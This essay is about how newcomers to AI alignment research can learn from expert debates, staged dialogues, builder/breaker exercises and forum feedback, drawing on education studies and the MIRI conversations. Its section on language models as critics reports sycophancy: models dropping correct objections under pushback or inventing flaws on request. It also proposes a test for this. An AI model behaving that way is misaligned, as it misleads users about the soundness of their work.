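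In *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017), the harder test questions described situations unlike those in the workbook. On these questions, pairs who watched a lesson improved by 1.08 standard deviations, students with a tutor by 1.07, and pairs who watched a lecture by 0.36, too little to rule out chance. The paper gives the difference between the two groups of pairs as 0.07 standard deviations, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.65. That would be a fairly large benefit from a change of format, though with 20 people in each group the estimate is rough.

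### What the successful observers did

Chi and colleagues classify even careful listening to a lecture as passive, and expect students to learn only a little more by copying out an answer or repeating what they heard. They expect students to learn more by producing something that the lesson did not contain, such as an explanation of their own, and more still by building on a partner's ideas.

The observers' behavior fits this account. On average, pairs who watched a lesson worked out 16.7 of the 22 workbook answers themselves and copied the rest, while pairs who watched a lecture worked out 10.9. Each person watching a lesson also made about 45 relevant comments to their partner, compared with 28 for those watching a lecture. Across all 20 pairs, those who made more comments tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.50.

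Chi and colleagues also found that none of the seven features of the videos they checked, including how many deep questions the tutor asked and how many mistakes the student made, predicted how much the observers learned. The researchers took this as evidence that the benefit came from what observers did, not directly from what they saw. But with at most 20 pairs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

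The observers were more interested in the student than in the tutor. When they discussed a lesson, they referred to the student's statements an average of 8.7 times and the tutor's 4.0 times. They also commented more on problems where the student made a mistake, averaging 8.4 comments compared with 5.3 on other problems. Chi and colleagues suggest that seeing somebody struggle encourages observers to try harder, and that beginners understand another beginner more easily than an expert.

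Newcomers who read the MIRI logs may therefore learn more from the passages where Ngo or Shah tries to restate Yudkowsky's view and gets it wrong than from Yudkowsky's longest explanations. But Ngo and Shah were not beginners, so some of their difficulties will mean little to newcomers.

Research on self-explanation helps to account for these results. Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself, including steps that the source leaves out, and people who do more of it tend to learn more. In an earlier experiment that Chi and colleagues describe, researchers told tutors not to give feedback or adapt their teaching to the student, and to ask only general questions, such as "What were you thinking there?" Their students learned as much as students with ordinary tutoring. In a pilot study that Chi and Roy mention, people who overheard a lesson on assembling a radio kit and explained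 things to themselves as they listened did as well as the people taking the lesson.

If these results apply to transcripts, a reader should learn more from working out why the expert gave one particular reply than from reading the next ten pages.

### Watching two people argue

A physics tutor teaches an answer they already know, whereas the speakers in an alignment debate each think the other is wrong. *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse* (Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner, 2024) reports an experiment that was closer to a debate. The researchers recruited 70 adults in parks and outside coffee shops in a large American city and asked what should happen to young people whose parents had brought them to the United States illegally as children. Before answering, each participant watched a video of two actors expressing opposite views on illegal immigration. Half saw the actors argue with each other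 for just under four minutes, and the other half saw each actor present almost the same ideas separately. The researchers continued only with people who thought the young immigrants should stay, because very few thought otherwise.

The table compares how participants explained their own opinions afterwards.

| | Saw an argument | Saw separate statements |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 186 | 138 |
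| Average number of ideas | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Discussed both staying and leaving | 46% | 29% |
| Directly weighed opposing reasons | 20% | 6% |
| Commented on the nature of the problem | 54% | 26% |

Each group had 35 people, so some of these differences involve very few participants. The 20% who weighed opposing reasons were seven people, compared with two in the other group. The evidence is better for the number of ideas and for comments on the problem itself, such as that it had many sides, because the two video groups differed significantly on both.

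In the argument, but not in the separate statements, the actors asked each other for evidence, admitted when they partly agreed and tried to settle what they were arguing about. Those moves may have caused the benefit. If so, readers should expect less from a transcript in which the speakers talk past each other.

Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier small study in which college students read an argument as text. There, too, the argument worked better than separate statements. Of these experiments, this study is the closest to reading a transcript.

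The researchers had expected that asking people about their own opinions might also help. Some participants saw no video but answered questions about whether the young people's parents, grandparents and other relatives should also stay. Only 4% of those who answered the questions before explaining their view discussed both staying and leaving, compared with 25% of those who answered them afterwards. Kuhn and colleagues call this a slight tendency, since each group had only about 30 people. The result doesn't contradict the research on self-explanation, because the questions were yes-or-no and gave people nothing new to explain. But it suggests that a student who only examines their own opinion may simplify it.

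These results measure how richly people thought, not whether their thinking was correct. Similarly, a student could finish reading the MIRI logs able to discuss both sides at length but no better at telling which proposals will fail.

### Learning from experts who may be wrong

Physics problems have known answers. In the lessons on diffusion, students made mistakes in 27 of the 70 problem sessions, and the tutor responded to the mistakes in all 27, so the observers knew who was wrong. Readers also see a conflict when Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether understanding can be separated from pursuing goals, and it may prompt them to think harder, but nobody can tell them which of the two needs correcting.

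The reader may also come to trust an expert for the wrong reasons. Collins's paper on sapphire describes a Glasgow group's attempt to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. In 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced the result, but after only a few days in Russia the group was convinced that the Russians were right, because they seemed so careful and honest. It stayed convinced even when a piece of sapphire the visitor had left behind gave poor readings for three weeks, and he then said he had misjudged its quality. In June 1999, after he had returned with another piece, the group finally got the high reading.

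The Glasgow team's trust turned out to be justified, and it gave them a reason to keep trying when a more suspicious group might have given up. Someone who reads thousands of words by a quick and confident debater may feel the same trust, but can't check it with a physical measurement, as the team could by measuring a crystal.

Observers pick up habits as well as ideas. In the lessons on diffusion, observers asked each other more questions when the student they were watching asked more (a correlation of 0.30). Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that observers copy good ways of learning. A reader of the MIRI logs could copy Yudkowsky's habit of asking for concrete cases, but could just as easily copy his habit of suggesting that someone who doubts an abstraction has failed to understand it. A student may find the second habit more tempting because it can be used against any critic.

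The experiments also measured learning soon after videos of less than half an hour, whereas research judgment takes years to develop. They are fairly good evidence that active readers will understand an expert's argument better if they see someone question it, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those readers will make better decisions on questions that the experts can't settle.

### A proposed exercise: predicting the next reply

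Transcripts don't come with a workbook, but readers can make one by covering the replies. The proposed exercise below is based on these experiments, but nobody seems to have tested it on alignment students.

1. Read a published exchange until one speaker makes a proposal or an objection, and cover the reply.
2. Write the reply that you think is right, in two or three sentences.
3. Write separately what you expect the expert to say.
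4. Uncover the reply and compare it with both of your answers.
5. Record what the expert noticed that you had missed, in the form of a question that you could ask about a different proposal. If you still prefer your own reply, record why.

In the MIRI debates, Ngo imagines a planner that only writes plans for made-up situations. A reader who covers up Yudkowsky's reply and tries to predict it might write that a plan could still be dangerous if nobody understood it well enough to check it. Yudkowsky actually replied that the planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous system, since someone could give it a real situation instead.

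The reader looked for a danger in the plan, while Yudkowsky looked at how little somebody would have to change to make the planner dangerous. In the last step, the reader might therefore write, "What is the smallest change that would make this unsafe?" They can then ask this about other proposals and see whether it turns up problems they would have missed. They can do this without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion. His reply leaves open whether anyone would make the change and whether developers could prevent it.

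The reader answers the second and third steps separately because they train different skills. Someone who predicts Yudkowsky correctly nine times out of ten has learned how he thinks, including any mistakes he makes regularly. They still have to work out what they believe themselves, as Peter Barnett did after working with Soares. The reader can also cover some of Ngo's replies to avoid practicing only one expert's habits.

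Two students could do the exercise together and compare their answers before they uncover the reply, since the pairs in the physics study did much better than people who watched alone. They could then bring a mentor only the cases where they still prefer their own answer. A mentor can deal with two or three of these in a few minutes, and the students may find it easier to say that Yudkowsky overlooked something than that the mentor did.

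It would also make sense to start with arguments that have since been settled, such as a dispute over a mathematical proof that turned out to contain an error. Readers could then check how often the reply that impressed them was correct, and how often they were right to prefer their own reply.

A training program could test the exercise by having half its students do it while the other half spent the same time reading the same pages. Everyone would then look for flaws in new proposals that the mentors had written, each with a deliberate mistake. The mentors could only plant mistakes they already understood, so the test could show whether students had learned to find familiar kinds of flaws but not whether they could recognize a new kind.

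## Writing a dialogue with an imagined critic

A student who covers up an expert's reply and tries to predict it is writing half of a dialogue. In a staged dialogue, the student writes both halves, without taking up anyone else's time or risking embarrassment. But the imagined critic knows only what the student knows.

### Critics in stories about rockets and software

Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published, takes place in a world that has airplanes and cannons but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and that nobody knows how to calculate a path that leads there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can simply steer on the way.

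Alfonso's objections resemble those that outsiders made to MIRI's own research. He asks why the institute studies cannonballs when everyone knows a cannon can't fire anything to the Moon. Beth says she knows this too, but her group studies an ideal cannonball circling a perfectly round, airless Earth because the mathematics of cannons already exists, and because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find this problem easy. Some readers said the story helped them understand why MIRI studied problems that looked so remote. These problems had misled adamShimi's circle. Another reader, who was new to MIRI, came away less convinced and expected real AI researchers to be much more competent than the engineers in the story.

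Readers also noticed that Alfonso never objects that engineers could launch a rocket, see where it goes and aim the next one better. Yudkowsky's answer for AI is that the first serious failure may kill everyone. Beth can't give this answer within the analogy, because a rocket that misses the Moon doesn't kill everyone. One commenter tried to fix this by writing new lines in which a stray rocket destroys the Earth, but another thought this strained the comparison. The choice of analogy affects which objections come up naturally, so a student who writes in this style should ask what the critic would say if the story were about AI.

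MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) has a different purpose, which is to teach tacit judgment. Amber, a philanthropist, doubts that making software secure needs to be a separate subject. Coral, a security professional, tries to explain the way of thinking it requires, which she calls "not entirely effable". She can describe the easier part, ordinary paranoia, which includes imagining how an attacker might break in, but she warns that people who have learned only this part may think they are safe. Dialogue suits this subject because Coral can respond to Amber's particular mistakes, as a mentor would. But Amber makes only the mistakes that Yudkowsky expected from a beginner, and a real student would also make others.

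Many authors skip the characters and list objections with a reply to each, as Carlsmith did in his appendix on experiments. This takes less space, and readers can go straight to the objection they share. Usually, though, each objection gets only one reply, while in a dialogue the critic can respond by explaining why the reply was inadequate.

### An imagined critic and the real one

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI, roughly human-level AI, would arrive. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of such AI arriving at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

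In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks the method in a staged dialogue. He argues with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, and with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. He labels some of Moravec's lines "imaginary" and marks a short exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil as real.

He mainly argues that the computation needed to build AGI depends on how much people know about building it, and that nobody can plot that knowledge on a graph. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the brain's computation is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive.

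A wholly invented character, Chris Humbali, keeps asking, "what if you're wrong?" Humbali thinks anyone who is unsure should move toward OpenPhil's forecast, because it spreads probability over more years. Yudkowsky invites readers to find the flaw before he gives his answer. His answer is that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away is spread out even more, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which few people would call humble. At the end, OpenPhil asks whether Yudkowsky is accusing it of arguing like Humbali, and he says no. Keeping the two characters apart was fair to Open Philanthropy, although it also gave Yudkowsky an easier opponent for much of the dialogue.

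Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that December. MIRI lists the reply beside the dialogue in its index of the 2021 conversations, so readers can compare Yudkowsky's imagined critic with a real person who held the view.

| Subject | The imagined critic | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| How people will build AGI | Almost certainly with current methods | Cotra had allowed for new methods and discussed them |
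| What the estimate is for | It gives at least a soft upper bound | It gives a soft upper bound, and this is much of its value |
| Moravec's forecast | It was obviously far too early | It was impressive for a forecast made decades ahead |
| The habit of predicting AI in 30 years | Cotra's 30 years could be a coincidence | The pattern is loose, and his own median was 40 years |
| The 20-watt comparison | Predicting AGI from power use is absurd | Power use would be informative if AI had improved with it as it has with computation |

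A soft upper bound is a date by which AGI will probably have arrived, because by then people could build it by brute force even if they had found no better method. Yudkowsky anticipated Karnofsky well on this point. On the others, the imagined critic either held a view that Karnofsky rejected or defended a view less well than he did. For example, Yudkowsky's character, an unnamed person on the internet, agrees that the 20-watt comparison is absurd and complains about it. Karnofsky said what evidence would make power use worth studying, which explains why someone might trust computation but not watts.

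Anticipating the objection also changed what Yudkowsky said. When OpenPhil first raises the soft upper bound, he answers that the methods Cotra had in mind probably wouldn't produce human-level intelligence at all. A list of objections might have stopped there, but in the dialogue OpenPhil asks how he can call the estimate predictably too late if it isn't even an upper bound. He replies that "there's some justice to that" now that he has written it out, and separates two claims he had been conflating. One is that biological estimates tell people very little about when AGI will arrive, and the other, which rests on his own view of AI, is that Cotra's dates are too late.

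Karnofsky was still unsatisfied, as he thought most of the dialogue attacked assumptions Cotra hadn't made and only this short passage addressed the argument he cared about. He also disagreed with its answer, because he expected something fairly close to existing methods to work, given enough computation and a few more decades of new ideas.

Elsewhere, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't write the critic's part. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. Yudkowsky argued that this implied absurd things about the past, such as that researchers with only the techniques of 2006 could match the AI of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing power. In the dialogue, the OpenPhil character denies this. When Eliezer asks why, the next line is a note that "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here". He then says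 that the unwritten argument doesn't convince him, and drafts a reply to it. Karnofsky's answer didn't address this argument about the past.

The blank turned out to be important. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, identifies the rate of algorithmic progress as the main reason Cotra's dates now look too late. She had assumed improvement of about 30% a year, but the later estimate is 200%, which would halve the computation needed roughly every seven and a half months. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on the other main parts of her model.

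The dialogue was less successful in other respects. Yudkowsky suspected that systems built like GPT-3 would not improve much beyond its level, and he expected a new approach to overturn Cotra's calculation. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, no shift of the kind he seemed to have in mind had happened by 2026, and progress from larger training runs had mostly continued as she assumed. The review still credits him with correctly arguing that AGI was likely to come sooner than her median estimate.

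When a student can't write a good reply for the critic, they should likewise leave a blank and send that part to a mentor. That way, they don't have to guess which part of the argument needs a real critic.

### The experiment with Chuck and Doug

In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) tested whether writing both sides of an argument helps people think about it. They randomly assigned 60 undergraduates, with an average age of 23, to one of two tasks, with 30 in each group. The students worked alone for 45 to 60 minutes.

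All the students read about two candidates for mayor of a city with high housing costs, teenage crime, traffic, unemployment and school dropouts. Ana Cruz promised seven measures, such as job training and a curfew for teenagers, and Maria Diaz promised six, such as better public transportation and more housing. One group wrote an argument between Chuck and Doug, two television commentators who supported different candidates. These students were told that the two men were evenly matched experts, and were asked to write the best-argued debate they could. The other group wrote an essay on the merits of each candidate.

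All the students then wrote a two-minute television talk in favor of their preferred candidate. Lastly, they read two historians' conflicting accounts of a fictional war and answered questions about why the accounts differed. Zavala and Kuhn used the answers to classify each student's view of knowledge. Absolutists think there are facts that people can know with certainty. Multiplists treat conflicting accounts as personal opinions, and evaluativists think people can judge such accounts by their evidence.

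| | Wrote a dialogue | Wrote an essay |
|---|---|---|
| **First task** | | |
| Average number of ideas | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Compared the candidates on one point | 17 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Compared them across several points | 25 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| **Television talk** | | |
| Average number of city problems mentioned | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Average number of proposed measures mentioned | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Made at least one unsupported claim | 20% | 60% |
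| **View of knowledge** | | |
| Absolutist | 0 | 8 |
| Multiplist | 12 | 9 |
| Evaluativist | 18 | 13 |

The talks are the more interesting result because both groups had the same task by then. They contained about the same number of ideas, but the dialogue writers' talks had more substance. Some essay writers just praised their candidate as trustworthy or determined. The dialogue writers more often linked a measure to a problem it might solve, compared the candidates and criticized a proposal. One of them complained that Diaz's plan to improve health care was vague and asked how she would do it.

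Zavala and Kuhn report that, relative to unsupported claims, the odds of a criticism were almost 40 times higher in the dialogue group than in the essay group, and the odds of a comparison were about 31 times higher. These figures make the effect look larger than it was, because the dialogue group made only about six unsupported claims in total, against about 32 in the essay group. In the first task, the clearest benefit was in comparing the two sides. The dialogues in that task did not contain reliably more single-point criticisms of a candidate than the essays did.

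Nobody measured the students' views of knowledge beforehand, so some of the difference in how many were absolutists could have been there from the start, though random assignment makes a large initial difference unlikely. Zavala and Kuhn don't claim that the change would last. They think writing a dialogue may have reminded students that two reasonable positions can conflict. They also accept that the students may have worked harder because writing for Chuck and Doug was more fun than writing an essay. One of the two researchers scored most of the first task and could see which texts were dialogues.

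The experiment differs most from an alignment student's situation in that the experimenters supplied the facts for both sides. Students could write good arguments for Chuck and Doug because they had a list of each candidate's promises. A student who invents a mentor's objections to a training method has no such list, and may include only objections that are easy to answer. The experiment also measured how fully people discussed the candidates, not whether they chose the better one. Zavala and Kuhn regard an imagined exchange as a useful substitute when a real one isn't available, but not as an equal replacement.

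Their instructions are still worth borrowing. Alfonso is not Beth's equal, and when she asks him to sketch his rocket's path, he answers, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon." An author who had to make the two evenly matched would have given Alfonso a better answer.

### Playing builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, used a stricter form of this dialogue in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. The dialogue has two roles, a builder and a breaker, and one person can play both. The builder proposes a way to train the system. The breaker describes a specific, plausible outcome of training in which the proposal fails. This outcome doesn't have to be likely, as long as the proposal doesn't rule it out. The builder then changes the proposal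 or starts again.

The following made-up exchange uses the training method from the three-month project. The builder wants an AI system to keep patients healthy, and plans to teach it the concept "healthy" from 10,000 cases that doctors have labeled. The breaker imagines that the system later replaces this concept with two more precise ones, "free of disease" and "free of symptoms". The two went together in every labeled case, so the labels don't determine which one the goal should refer to. In the breaker's scenario, the system picks "free of symptoms" and gives everyone painkillers.

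The builder adds cases in which a patient feels well but has a disease. The breaker then supposes that the system makes a distinction that medicine hasn't discovered yet, so doctors can't label cases that differ in that way.

Next, the builder has the system stop and ask a doctor whenever a new distinction would change what it does. The breaker replies that the system has to put the question into words the doctor understands, and those words are too crude to make the distinction, so the doctor approves something without knowing what it is. The builder then has to find a way for the system to explain new concepts, or limit the method to cases where doctors can understand the difference.

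After three rounds, the student has a narrower claim and a fairly exact statement of the remaining problem. The student has also seen each patch fail for a similar reason, and may notice the pattern before a mentor mentions it.

The procedure is deliberately harsh. A method that fails in one imagined case might still work in most real ones, so a student shouldn't abandon a project just because the breaker won a round. The procedure also doesn't guard against a weak breaker. If the student can't think of another failure, the proposal may be sound, or the student may have run out of ideas. Swapping roles with another student for the last round would help show which is true.

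### Passing as the other side

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011. A person answers questions as if they held the opposing view, and people who hold that view answer the same questions. Judges read the unsigned answers and try to pick out the impostor. If they do no better than chance, the person passes.

To use this in mentoring, a student could write the objection they expect from their mentor to some proposal, while the mentor writes a real one. A third person rewrites both in similar language and shows them to people who share the mentor's view, who try to spot the student's version. The test needs a fair number of judges. If each has a 70% chance of spotting the student's version, the student would still fool at least half of a group of ten about 15% of the time.

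In a small field, ten judges may be hard to find. A student can instead ask the mentor to correct the summary, as Ngo did in the MIRI debates. Shah did the same by email before he published summaries of the debates in his newsletter. In his reply, which appears in Shah and Yudkowsky's log, Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" and offered "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo" instead. A judge in a blind test would only have said whether the summary sounded right, so Shah might not have learned which words were wrong. But a mentor who knows who wrote a summary may accept it out of politeness or tiredness.

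The test would probably have caught some of the lines that Yudkowsky gave to OpenPhil. A colleague of Karnofsky's who read the claim that current methods would almost certainly produce AGI might have suspected that an outsider wrote it. The request for a soft upper bound would have been harder to identify as an outsider's. But passing the test shows only that someone can imitate a view. A student who has read everything a mentor has published might pass by using the mentor's favorite phrases, and an objection can be mistaken even if the student imitates it perfectly.

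### Language models as the critic

A student can also ask a language model to play the critic. Unlike an imagined critic, a model can raise a point the student has never thought of. The student can ask it basic questions without worrying about tiring a mentor or getting a weaker reference, so it might help most with objections the student is too embarrassed to take to a mentor.

It is harder to say how often a model finds a real flaw in a conceptual argument, because somebody has to decide which of its objections are correct, and experienced people in this field may disagree about that too. A polished objection can also be irrelevant, which a newcomer will find hard to notice.

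Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. A student who writes "here is my proposal" may get praise and a few small suggestions. If the student argues back, the model may withdraw a correct objection. Asking for harsh criticism can cause the reverse problem, because the model may invent serious-sounding faults in a sound argument to satisfy the request.

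A mentor could measure both problems with a small test. The mentor writes ten sound arguments and ten that each contain one deliberate error, and the student gives each to the model in a separate conversation, as the work of a stranger. If the model finds all ten errors but also reports a fatal flaw in nine of the sound arguments, its verdict that an argument is flawed is almost no evidence of a real flaw, though its particular objections may still be worth reading. The student can then submit the same arguments as their own work and see how many verdicts change. Like the proposed test of the prediction exercise, this one would cover only familiar kinds of error.

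The student should write the critic's part before asking the model for its version. Otherwise they lose the practice the dialogue was meant to give them, and they may defer to the model as they might to a mentor. Comparing the two versions shows which objections the student missed, and the student can bring the mentor any they still can't answer.

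## Forum comments as critique of newcomers' posts

A student who has run out of objections to their own argument can post it on LessWrong and let strangers look for more. This takes none of a mentor's time, and some of the strangers will hold views the student has never considered. But moderators have to approve the post first, and then someone has to think it worth answering.

### The first review

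LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post and comment before they appear. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they look for a clear introduction, sound habits of reasoning and some awareness of earlier discussion. They set a higher standard for posts about AI, because so many newcomers want to write about it. Beginners with a question or a half-formed idea can use the site's open threads, where the standard is much lower.

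Moderators used to let in most posts that were earnest or reasonably well written, and often downvoted the weak ones themselves. *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) explains that they feared this approach would fail if many people arrived at once, so they considered rejecting far more posts. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from the same period, warned users to expect heavier moderation, "especially for newer users".

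The site displays rejected posts on a public page, without the author's name, so that anyone can check the moderators' decisions. Moderators usually choose from a list of standard reasons and often add their own message. *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists these reasons, which include ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and introductory-level AI content. The moderators present this as gentler than the old system, since the author gets quick feedback from one person and avoids downvotes from many.

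A standard reason is much less useful than a mentor's objection. "Muddled reasoning" covers strange premises, conclusions that don't follow and misunderstandings of how language models work. Unless the moderator adds a message, the author has to guess which of these applies and where. One moderator wrote in 2025 that they try to spend only a few minutes on each new user. That is long enough to see whether a post is clear and whether the author has read anything on the subject, but seldom long enough to find the false step in a long conceptual argument. A moderator's decision to reject or approve a post is therefore weak evidence of whether its idea is right.

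Nobody seems to have published the share of first posts that moderators reject. In spring 2023, a moderator estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day and that two or three a day from newer users met the standard. The team was also rejecting a few posts a day, but the moderator didn't say how many it approved. Someone could count the rejections on the public page, but they would also need the number of approved first posts to calculate the rate.

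### Posts that a language model wrote

Moderators with only a few minutes rely partly on style, and language models have made style less informative. In the comments on the site's 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a moderator said the site received four or five submissions a day written by language models, most of them much worse than what people wrote themselves. The policy barred first-time authors from using any AI text. Established users could use a model if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, checked every claim and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant.

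*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of these rules in 2026. Authors must now use a labeled block for text that a model wrote or substantially edited. They can still use a model for research or light editing without a label. Software rejects posts, including those by established users, that score too high on a test for AI writing, and the moderators said they would make the test stricter. A newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of labeled blocks.

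The moderators' main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony, and readers assume that its author believes each claim and can explain why. This matters for anyone who posts to learn. If a model wrote the sentence a commenter criticizes, the commenter may be correcting a belief the student never held, and the student can't say what led to the mistake.

The rules also have drawbacks. One commenter on the 2025 policy, who was not a native English speaker, had original ideas but needed a language model to check grammar and technical terms. A moderator replied that the team had no time to investigate who had a good reason for using one. The 2026 allowance for light editing should help such writers. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, objected to the 2026 version because he dictates his drafts, has a model turn them into prose and then edits the result. Moderators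 told him that his posts were fine and that people whose posts were more heavily edited could ask for a check before publishing. Newcomers will find it harder to show that their posts are fine, because they have no popular earlier posts to point to.

Some users use the model only as a critic. One asked a model how an alignment researcher who works with current AI methods would respond to a draft, and reported that the post was "now much better" and still unpublished.

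### What votes tell the author

Once a post is public, readers vote it up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, determines how prominently the site shows it. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so established users have more influence over what others read. If a user's total karma falls below zero, or readers downvote several of their submissions in a row, the moderators review the user again and may limit how often they can post.

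The notice LessWrong prepared for new users also set a starting limit of three comments a day and one post a week. If the limit covers replies on an author's own post, a newcomer who receives six good objections needs two days to answer each one once, and some of the critics may have stopped reading by then.

Readers of a comment can cast a second vote to show whether they agree with it. This lets them upvote a well-argued point they think is false. Posts have no agreement vote, so a newcomer whose post falls to minus five can't tell whether readers rejected the conclusion, found the argument careless or had seen the topic too often.

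When LessWrong introduced agreement votes across the site, one user worried that they would replace written criticism. Previously, this user could only register disagreement by writing a comment, which meant working out exactly what was wrong. The user worried that people might now satisfy the urge to object by voting, without giving the author a reason. Another user saw a comment with +8 karma and −9 agreement and felt like never commenting on the site again. Others were pleased to learn that people valued a comment even though they disagreed with it. Nobody seems to have measured whether written objections became rarer.

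Scores can be a misleading measure of quality. In 2025 a user compared two of their own comments from one discussion. The one written with a language model's help had 13 upvotes and the unaided one had 1, but a moderator thought the unaided one was better. Another user recalled that in March 2023 they had posted, as an experiment, an AI-assisted critique of the hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at the same basic concepts, and that it received some upvotes. A student should treat a high score as a sign that people liked reading the post, and look to the comments for evidence about the argument.

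### A newcomer argues with the Alignment Forum

Newcomers can earn membership in the Alignment Forum. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) advised them to comment on the Forum's posts through LessWrong, and said that authors whose work members often promoted would become candidates for membership. According to *Welcome and FAQ*, everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply, but Forum readers see the reply only if a member promotes it. If a member promotes a newcomer's post, the newcomer can join the discussion of that post on the Forum. The Forum had between 50 and 100 members in 2021.

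A machine learning researcher who had co-written a post for the Forum found this system baffling. The researcher had applied and heard nothing, then learned from a moderator that nobody was currently responsible for admitting people. The researcher wrote that it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get the post onto the Forum. The researcher suggested several changes in a public thread, and another moderator replied at length. The thread shows how comments can change a newcomer's proposal, though these proposals concerned the Forum's rules rather than alignment.

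| The researcher's point | What the moderator's reply supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum is closed to outsiders | A distinction: members are like a journal's editors, and outsiders can still submit work through LessWrong | The researcher asked the site to explain this clearly |
| Newcomers should get a trial membership | A likely harm: people get angry when someone takes access away | The researcher accepted the harm but still thought a refusal to hold trials looked unhealthy |
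| New authors should have a separate channel | A shortage of staff, and a risk that too few people would use a separate site | The moderator would reconsider with a larger team |
| Authors should be able to request promotion and hear why it was refused | A cost: explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff | The moderator offered a yes or no within 24 hours to anyone who asked |

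The argument about closure became clearer when the researcher noticed that the moderator was using "closed" differently. The researcher meant that outsiders had no way to become members, and thought the moderator meant that the Forum set a high standard for what it displayed. The researcher then dropped the word and asked how much access people wanted. For the rest of the thread, the researcher mainly pressed for a way to ask about a decision, a narrower and more practical request than open membership.

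The moderator also answered more specifically than a form letter would have when the researcher asked whether their own record was good enough for membership. The moderator said it wasn't, and that the researcher would need more relevant papers or excellent references. But the researcher's field studies how to make AI systems' reasoning visible, and the moderator admitted to a possible blind spot there, because much of that work appeared in ordinary computer science venues that the moderators didn't follow.

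By August 2021 the Forum was accepting submissions directly from non-members, and its FAQ compared members to curators. Both changes match what the researcher had asked for, although the moderators may have had other reasons. The researcher's application had at first received no reply, and from that the researcher learned only that the form didn't work. The later replies were useful largely because the moderator had facts that the researcher lacked, such as the size of the staff and how many people asked about promotion (one or two a month). Someone commenting on a theory of how an AI's goals might change rarely has facts like these to offer.

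### Who replies and who stays away

Three years after its launch, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five per post. That average includes authors' replies to their critics and doesn't separate newcomers from famous researchers. There seem to be no published figures for how many alignment posts receive a substantive reply, or how often senior researchers comment on newcomers' work. Someone could produce them by randomly sampling first posts from the public record and sorting the replies, though they would need a rule for what counts as substantive.

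In a 2019 thread about what discouraged people from taking part, Rohin Shah, who later debated Yudkowsky in the MIRI conversations, gave some reasons for a senior researcher to stay away. He wrote that most of the audience on the two sites shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he did not. He associated these assumptions with MIRI but called them "viewpoint X" because he couldn't define them precisely. People who held this viewpoint tended to think about extremely powerful AI and to describe an AI's goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They wanted each idea to connect by logical steps to a complete solution. They cared more about precision than about methods that would survive some errors, and they expected that anything that could go wrong would.

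Shah thought several of these habits were reasonable in moderation. He objected most to the emphasis on utility functions and precision. But he stayed away mainly because so few people on the sites thought as he did.

When asked for evidence, he pointed to his own series of posts on how an AI could learn human values. He had written the first two chapters largely to prepare this audience for the third, which contained his real view but received fewer upvotes. The drop might have occurred because people often abandon a long series partway through, but some first-chapter posts closer to his own view had also scored lower than their neighbors. He then looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, set aside the newsletters and a retrospective, and judged that all the rest came from viewpoint X. This was one person's classification of a small sample, and the audience may have changed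 a good deal since 2019.

Shah also described a drawback of posting that authors rarely mention. If someone who valued exact precision criticized his work, he thought it fairly likely that the comment would not help him, but "I'll feel obligated to reply anyway". Another participant advised him not to feel obliged, and Shah agreed but said he found this hard. The participant had also requested a feature that would let authors answer such comments in a couple of clicks, which might have let them reply courteously with much less work.

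The same participant urged Shah to keep posting even if nobody engaged usefully with his ideas, so that they would at least be public. Another suggestion was to recruit more researchers with other views. Shah thought this would make the sites more attractive to him but wasn't sure it was a good idea overall, because he already found discussion between people with different views difficult. He was equally doubtful about asking the existing audience to consider other views more seriously, since people who tried to restate his position would probably get it wrong at first.

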